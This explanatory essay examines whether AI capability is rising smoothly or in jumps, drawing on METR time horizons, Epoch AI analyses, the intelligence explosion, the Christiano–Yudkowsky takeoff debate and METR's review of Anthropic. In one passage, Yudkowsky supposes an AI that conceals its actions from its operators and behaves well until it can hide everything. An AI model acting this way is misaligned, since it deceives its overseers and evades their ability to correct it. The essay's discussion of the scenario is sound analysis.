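In November METR added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the way developers train reasoning models, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer immediately.

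Even within software, success half the time is a low standard for many purposes. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains why it doesn't publish horizons at 99 per cent reliability. It would need around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of lengths, with far fewer than 1 per cent of them faulty. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98 per cent, so every model would have a 99 per cent horizon of zero. Horizons of months or years raise a different problem, because most projects that take people that long involve working with others, and none of METR's tasks do.

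Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the graph with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that staff give to AI. The horizons at 80 per cent reliability, estimated from the models' ECI scores, were 33 times as long as the horizon in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google, a gap of five to five and a half doublings. If real work were on the same curve but behind, it would be about a year and a half behind at the current pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted.

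Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on its own index, the ECI. A smooth rise in either measure is therefore evidence of progress on what the benchmarks test, but progress in other intellectual work could be slower or less even.

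### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

A steady line on the ECI would be good evidence against jumps, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether such a line was the best description. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas for these curves, t is time and the other letters are numbers determined by the fit.

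| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace or both |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two if the data favour a break | A change of pace at some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
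| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that grow by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Unlimited capability at the date t₀ |

Because Epoch AI had already put the horizon on a logarithmic scale, a single straight line means ordinary exponential growth, and the exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The hyperbola is the only one of the smooth curves whose shape singles out a date, because it goes to infinity at t₀.

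A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then repeated this process, adding one model at a time, until it reached the end of the data. The main test was the average error over the six months after each fit. Epoch AI tried four ways of preparing the data, including one that kept frequent releases from looking like fast progress, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

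Across the three measures on which progress had accelerated, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up abruptly.

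"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 1.81. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, released that September, scored 2.16 at its highest setting. Before the acceleration, a gain of that size (0.35 units) took a year, so on this scale the reasoning models arrived about nine months ahead of the earlier trend. That is strong evidence against perfectly smooth progress, but the jump was modest, and people who followed the field could use GPT-4-like models and reasoning models side by side for months.

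WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a set-up that developers had not targeted in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

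### How soon anyone could notice

People may fail to recognise an acceleration while it is happening, even if they can date it later. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating models whose capability suddenly began to rise twice as fast, giving them noisy scores on simulated benchmarks, and checking how soon their method detected the change. It took two to three months when the noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Detection time depended far more on the noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, but an eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

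The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models did not accelerate, it still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and 54 per cent of the time in the worst conditions. If one period in ten contained a real doubling of pace and the method never missed one, a hundred periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so more than three quarters of the alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

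On the real scores, the method put a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of two chosen as the threshold for an alarm. April was five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, so the best-fitting date is again a poor guide to when an event happened. Anyone who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have somewhat underestimated progress over the following year.

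### A forecast that progress would level off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had set records for the time horizon between 2019 and November 2025 and fitted an S-curve,

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

in which d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. An S-curve starts out looking exponential, is steepest halfway up, and then flattens. The fit put the halfway point at 6 June 2025, so the fastest progress would already have been over. The average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

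This comparison favoured the S-curve for reasons that have little to do with how well it predicts the future. The S-curve has an extra adjustable number, and the errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves. Squaring errors in minutes also gives most of the weight to the newest models. A 50 per cent error is two minutes for GPT-4 but more than an hour for GPT-5. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which treats those two errors as equal. It had also explained that it distrusts S-curves here because the early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Far below the halfway point, σ(x) is almost exactly e^x, so tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

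Later measurements quickly refuted the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, here June 2025, so its ceiling should be about twice that month's horizon. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly four and a half hours or less. METR had already published a longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but that model was not among the 15. On 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon of about 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 5.3 hours is above the ceiling. November's 27-hour horizon is about six times the ceiling.

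Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model with two S-curves:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

One curve describes the underlying language model, and the other describes what reasoning training adds. Their estimated halfway points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Growth should therefore have begun to slow in the second half of 2026, but METR's November report shows no sign of this. This test is weaker than the one the simple S-curve failed, because METR changed its tasks and few models have come out since June.

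One mathematical result from the two-part model doesn't depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues proved that if several technologies each follow an S-curve, mature at evenly spaced times and multiply one another's effects, their product grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its halfway point, then levels off. An apparently continuous curve may therefore reflect a series of separate inventions, each with a beginning that could be dated. Its smoothness also wouldn't show when growth was about to end, since growth would last only as long as new inventions kept arriving. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, and their stated aim was to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

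### Whether equal steps on a scale are equal steps in capability

*General capability* (Lewis, August 2026) argues that the numbers on the vertical axis aren't meaningful enough to support arguments about jumps, acceleration and plateaus. To say how fast capability is rising, researchers need an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Degrees Celsius form such a scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks don't form an interval scale. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that she is 50 per cent better.

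Lewis's best example compares two consecutive versions of Claude Opus. METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so if minutes are equal units of capability, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update was log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis estimates that one doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's raw score, the share of tasks a model completes, so the update would correspond to about 8 points.

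| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 289 | 426 | 1.5 times as large |
| Doublings | 6.2 | 1.3 | About a fifth |

He admits that the comparison is a little unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon was hard to measure. Using horizons at 80 per cent reliability, the update was only 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. But any exponential eventually produces similar results.

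Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in time horizons may come from people and not from AI. The time someone needs for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them, and a less able person takes a constant multiple of the time a more able one does. For instance, METR's staff were about ten times as fast as its hired testers at tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing horizon.

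One can reply that time is what matters in practice. An employer who can hand over a 12-hour job instead of a 5-hour one gains seven hours, which a logarithmic scale would hide. Lewis takes this reply seriously but points out that if minutes are the true scale, a mathematics student must be many orders of magnitude better at the subject than a five-year-old. It would also mean that an AI system could be a thousand times better than an expert and still take far too long to discover general relativity.

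The ECI has a subtler version of the same fault, because the size of its intervals depends on the choice of the logistic function. With α equal to 1, raising a score from 27 to 50 per cent is worth one unit, and raising it from 88 to 98 per cent is worth 1.9. If Epoch AI had used the cumulative bell curve instead, and the first step were still worth one unit, the second would be worth 1.4. Other S-shaped functions can fit benchmark scores equally well. Lewis accepts that the choice of function makes little difference to the overall picture. He worries more about which benchmarks go into the index, since people keep designing new ones to suit current models.

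### Whether the acceleration of 2024 was real

The reasoning models of 2024 came out alongside many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where these models are strongest. Lewis thinks these benchmarks may have biased the index towards the models' strengths and made it look as though their general progress had sped up. His evidence is that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without a statistical correction that pulls the estimates together.

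He sees the same pattern in METR's suite. The shortest quarter of its tasks are mostly single steps in software work, while most of the rest need many steps in a row. Longer tasks magnify small gains in reliability, as strict scoring did in Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic tests. A model improving at a constant rate would therefore appear to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the long ones, at a score of about 25 per cent, which is about where the graph of horizons bends.

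This join between two kinds of task would also explain why changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25 per cent, rather than raising it. METR's method fits one slope to all the tasks. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it falls below 50 per cent success at a shorter task length.

Epoch AI's results make it unlikely that the acceleration is only an artefact. The acceleration remained when Epoch AI estimated the mathematics index question by question, allowing each question its own difficulty and sharpness, and when it corrected for frequent releases. Even if the new benchmarks' extra sharpness, a factor of 1.5 to 2, raised the measured pace by the same factor, it would explain at most the bottom of Epoch AI's range of two to three. The doubling time of the horizon also shortened again in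 2025, when the best models were well past the short tasks.

Lewis has answers to some of this. The bend in the mathematics index looks smaller to him than the one in the ECI, as he would expect if the index's older questions diluted the effect, though he concedes that he may be seeing what he would like to see. WeirdML, a single benchmark of low sharpness, didn't accelerate, which fits his theory but also fits Epoch AI's explanation that nobody had trained models for it. Models probably did begin to improve faster at mathematics and programming in 2024, but nobody knows by how much. A better test would be a large set of tasks from before 2024, hard enough to challenge the models of 2026, with results for every model in between, but no such set appears to exist.

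### What any rescaling would leave unchanged

Lewis thinks that the data can roughly support only the order of models on the ECI, not the size of the gaps between them. If so, the true scale of capability could stretch some parts of the ECI and compress others, as long as it kept the models in the same order. A straight line could become an exponential or an S-curve, an acceleration could become a slowdown, and the jump of September 2024 could be small or enormous. Several common claims then lose their meaning, including "progress is a continual exponential". That claim is roughly true of time horizons and false of the ECI, and without an interval scale, no fact about the models makes either measure the right one to use.

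Any such rescaling preserves the order of the models and the dates on which they reach a given score. If GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, it scores higher on every rescaled version. If a definition of AGI sets a pass mark on a fixed test, rescaling the test changes neither which model passes first nor when. Lewis's objection is therefore much more damaging to claims about whether capability jumps than to claims about when it reaches a threshold. It also doesn't affect comparisons in months, such as how long a rival took to match a leading model's score, because calendar time is an interval scale.

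GPT-4 was the fourth of the 15 record-setting models that Ge and colleagues list. The first four records took just over four years, from February 2019 to March 2023. GPT-4 then held the record for nearly eight months, until OpenAI released a revised version, and ten more models had set records by November 2025. These counts don't depend on how much better each model was, but they depend on how companies time their releases. As Lewis points out, a laboratory that released one big advance as a hundred slight upgrades would set a hundred records instead of one.

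## Whether AI that does AI research could break the trend

The trends in loss, time horizons and benchmark scores come from years in which people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement could speed up the next, and the smooth trends so far would then be a poor guide to later progress. This is the strongest reason to expect that an identifiable moment is still to come.

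### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement, and they use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

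Good's argument explains why improvement could continue without people, but not how fast it would go. A cleverer machine is better at finding improvements, but the easy ones get used up first. A simple equation allows for both effects:

dA/dt = cA^p

A is the ability of the best AI systems, c is a constant, and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

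| Value of p | Ability at time t, starting from A₀ | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | (√A₀ + ct/2)² | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | A₀e^(ct) | The same |
| 2 | A₀/(1 − cA₀t) | Half as long |

If p is below 1, ability keeps growing but falls further and further behind an exponential. If p equals 1, ability follows Altman's continual exponential. If p is above 1, ability goes to infinity at a finite date, which is t = 1/(cA₀) when p = 2.

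Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last (a p of about 1.32), the doublings would take 3.6 months, 2.88 months, 2.30 months and so on. Any number of them would fit within 3.6/(1 − 0.8) = 18 months.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 hours |
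| 5 | 12.1 | 864 hours, or about 5 months of full-time work |
| 10 | 16.1 | About 14 years of full-time work |
| 20 | 17.8 | About 14,000 years of full-time work |

Chips or electricity would run short before anything became infinite, so month 18 is only the date by which the equation must have stopped applying. But the curve singles out that date however the axes are scaled, which an exponential cannot do. It has no jump before then, although the first ten doublings take 16 months and the next ten take less than two.

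The date is very sensitive to the shrinking factor. A factor of 0.9 gives 36 months and 0.95 gives 72, while at 1 the date never comes. Figures already given imply a factor of roughly 0.94 per doubling in recent years, which would put the date more than five years away. The horizon's doubling time fell from about 135 days in 2025 to about 110 in late 2026, while the horizon itself doubled about three and a half times. METR changed its tasks between those two measurements, so a factor of 1 remains possible.

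Lewis's complaint about scales applies to p, since the same progress has p = 1 when measured in hours and p = 0 when measured on the ECI, which rises linearly. It doesn't apply to the date, because if the horizon went to infinity in month 18, its logarithm would too.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued for years about whether takeoff would be gradual or abrupt. Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, output takes 23 years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world is used to. AI Impacts, a research group, contrasts his definition with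 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first. If a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, investors would already have funded it, and it would be transforming the economy when the better one arrived. Before anyone could raise money for an AI that could take over the world, someone else should have raised half as much, six months earlier, for an AI that could only transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

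He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021, in a published chat log credited to him and Christiano. He agreed that some part of the process is always continuous, but denied that smooth progress in the technology has to produce smooth progress in its effects. The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago, had almost been able to do so an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower.

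His clearest example is the neutron multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile produces. At k = 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 neutrons in total before the reaction dies out. In a nearly identical pile with k = 1.001, a population of neutrons grows to about 22,000 times its original size in 10,000 generations and keeps growing. If self-improvement works like this, AI that is mediocre at it might come only a month, or an hour, before AI that is great at it.

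Yudkowsky also pointed to chimpanzees, which on his estimate have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. A modest change to an ape's brain still opened up a huge range of new abilities at once, so such changes exist and a developer might find one.

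Another of his arguments doesn't depend on a jump in ability. Suppose an AI system wants to act against its operators' wishes and gets steadily better at hiding what it does. It behaves well while it can conceal only 95 per cent of its actions, because it would be caught, and acts on its wishes once it can conceal everything. Its operators would see its behaviour change suddenly even though its skill had improved smoothly.

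Christiano's measure seems to fit Altman's claim less well than Yudkowsky allows, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both mix the question of how evenly capability rises with the question of how evenly the economy responds.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that steady exponential growth in AI can produce a takeoff that is not slow by Christiano's definition. Suppose that AI accounts for 1 per cent of world output and doubles every six months, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. World output then rises by 6 per cent in the first year, 14 in the second, 42 in the third and 113 in the fourth. Output more than doubles in the fourth year without first having doubled over any four-year period, so the takeoff does not count as slow.

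Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth on trend until AI abruptly killed everyone.

In his 2023 interview with Fridman, Altman said he thought the safest world was one in which AGI came soon and took off slowly, and that he was very afraid of a fast takeoff. *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a reason for wanting both. If AGI comes while chips are scarce, nobody can suddenly run it on an enormous stock of spare computing power. Preferring this outcome did not commit Altman to predicting it.

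### How often technologies have jumped

Striking examples of discontinuities are easy to find after the fact, so AI Impacts tried to estimate how often they occur. It examined nearly forty technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure, the span of the longest bridge and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled, and called it large if it exceeded 100 years. Its 2020 summary reported ten events that were clearly large, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

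That is about one large jump for every four trends. The rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after suspecting that they contained a jump. Many of the trends are also long. If the average trend covered 200 years, ten jumps in forty trends would mean that a trend has one jump every 800 years on average, or a chance of about 0.1 per cent in any given year.

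This makes large jumps rare, but not extremely so, and supports Christiano's view as a starting point. But almost none of these technologies helped to design their own successors, so the base rate is weak evidence about a feedback loop. The reasoning models of 2024 were about nine months ahead of trend on the ECI, which is far from a large discontinuity by the same measure.

### What METR found at Anthropic

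METR has come closest to measuring the feedback loop from outside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

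The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

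METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This is the mediocre self-improvement that Christiano predicted, and it has lasted months rather than hours. It does not refute Yudkowsky's point about k, because a loop just below the threshold would also look mediocre.

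Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic's extensive redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

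The most serious doubt concerns the 80 per cent. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that later discussed METR's report, notes that the ECI's roughly twofold acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when it sped up by about the same factor. Each company has thus sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice to four times its old pace. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI, with AI-driven research playing little part.

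This account fits the lower figure that METR got for the whole industry, and METR's view that other causes were important in 2025. It is harder to assess against METR's judgement about the present, because the reasons for that judgement are redacted. If reasoning training arrived late, Anthropic's trend would be a steeper straight line, whereas a feedback loop should keep making the line steeper.

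Observers also disagree about the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show one step up at Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. If so, capability at Anthropic both jumped and accelerated in 2026. The graph includes too few models to show which interpretation is right.

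### What a doubled pace requires, and the bottlenecks

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and she takes a range of two to three. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the output of research is proportional to

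√(labour × experimental compute)

so with compute unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, which pushes her estimate to about ten. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. This measure is firmer, but the company says it almost certainly overstates the real gain.

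The square root matters a great deal because using it means assuming that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. Suppose instead that a project takes 50 days of thinking and coding and 50 days of waiting for experiments. Researchers who work ten times as fast finish in 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8, and infinitely fast ones still need 50. On this view, no explosion can follow, because experiments cap the speed-up at two.

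Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that Anthropic has already got about a twofold speed-up from more labour without running into such a cap, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the objection. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that this was always the more plausible version of the objection. Some better methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not find them without more training compute. METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material. Davidson later revised his post to make its conclusions conditional on taking METR's report at face value.

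### Two conditions for an explosion

If the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half and stays there, growth is faster but still exponential. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, even with no additional chips or people.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the conditions from a fuller version of the growth equation:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

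R is the amount of research done, δ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI can raise R by doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it already performs (efficiency) or by becoming able to perform more research tasks (capability).

To break the trend, AI would need both to become more efficient and to take on more research tasks. If AI gets ever more efficient but some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast research can go. When people are needed for a tenth of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, even infinitely fast AI speeds up research only tenfold. If AI can do more and more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the total amount of work hardly grows.

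Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, which is the number of doublings gained for each doubling of cumulative research. An explosion happens only if both returns exceed 1. In the simple equation, p exceeds 1 exactly when the smaller return exceeds 1.

| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the return | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
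| Share of simulations above 1 | 56 per cent | 85 per cent |

The efficiency figure is the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 in logarithmic units, divided by the yearly growth in research staff, 0.86. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to compute.

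Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. His more robust result is that the efficiency return was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. He used a horizon that doubled every 131 days, so November's faster figure would raise the capability return but not the efficiency return. The efficiency data come partly from a small set of open-weight models, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the two conditions may be necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

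### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

METR's report led some forecasters to bring their dates forward sharply. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", forecasts when AI will become a superhuman researcher, roughly the point at which a company forced to choose would keep its AI over the best human researchers in the world. In August 2026 even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than anyone else on the team, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it would likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than AGI in the broad sense.

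They estimated from METR's findings that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They then tried several methods.

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
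| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods draw on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so one mistake could move several dates at once. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the acceleration, the first method starts from the wrong number. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions. Three months earlier, their model gave the present situation less than a 4 per cent chance, so they should also be humble about the next twelve months, for which their forecast could be wrong in either direction.

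### Whether acceleration without a jump would still be "no moment"

Capability would not jump even during an explosion, because every curve the growth equation can produce is continuous until the date at which it breaks down. A company that tested its models daily would see each one only slightly ahead of the last. But Altman denies that there is an identifiable moment because an exponential looks the same everywhere, and that reason would no longer apply.

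Faster progress would also shorten the period in which it is unclear whether "AGI" applies. In the example of the thousand-task list with no agreed pass mark, that period lasted about two years, but at twenty times the pace it would last little more than a month. The term would be just as vague, but hardly anyone would need a more exact date.

The point at which a loop becomes self-sustaining can be hard to recognise, because little changes at first. After 100 generations, a population of neutrons has shrunk by 10 per cent at k = 0.999 and grown by 11 per cent at k = 1.001. The physicists in Chicago knew from their instruments that the pile had gone critical on 2 December 1942, but the public did not find out until 1945. Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so nobody can yet tell whether AI research is above or below the threshold of 1.

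Anthropic has already had trouble dating a threshold in its own safety policy. The policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR similarly disagreed with the company over an early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed at the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much AI research is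 done by AI, which would give outsiders something closer to the physicists' instruments.

People might notice no change in their daily lives when the threshold is crossed, but a great deal some months later, when labs release systems far beyond the current ones. They would date the shock to that release, though historians would trace its cause to the earlier crossing of the threshold.

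## How GPT-4 fares against definitions of AGI

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived, though most forecasts put it in the future. Their argument began with GPT-4. Between 2023 and 2025, different research teams judged the model to be an early AGI, an AGI of the lowest grade, or 27 per cent of the way to AGI. The teams disagreed about some of its abilities, but much more about what AGI requires, so their verdicts are mainly evidence about whether "AGI" has a sharp boundary.

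### Microsoft's "sparks"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of the model that was still in development. Because GPT-4 might have seen standard benchmark questions in training, they mostly made up unusual tasks and asked follow-up questions.

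One task was to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers in a poem where every line rhymes. Another was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The version the team tested could not handle images, but its code produced a recognisable animal. When the team deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to restore it, the model put it on the head. The team also described a person who moves a file in a shared folder without telling a colleague, and asked where the colleague would look for it. GPT-4 answered such questions so well that the team rated its theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, as very advanced.

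Bubeck and colleagues openly reported GPT-4's failures in planning. They asked it to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14, or two sevens, so the 4 must become a 6, but GPT-4 didn't find this. When they asked for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, it began with a line that made no sense backwards. Both tasks require looking ahead before writing, but GPT-4 produced one token at a time and could not go back.

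GPT-4 also did better when it wrote out its steps. On sums of the form A × B + C × D with single-digit numbers, it was right 58 per cent of the time when it answered at once. When told to write out the steps, it got every sum right, even with numbers up to 40. GPT-4 already had some of the ability that reasoning models later used by default.

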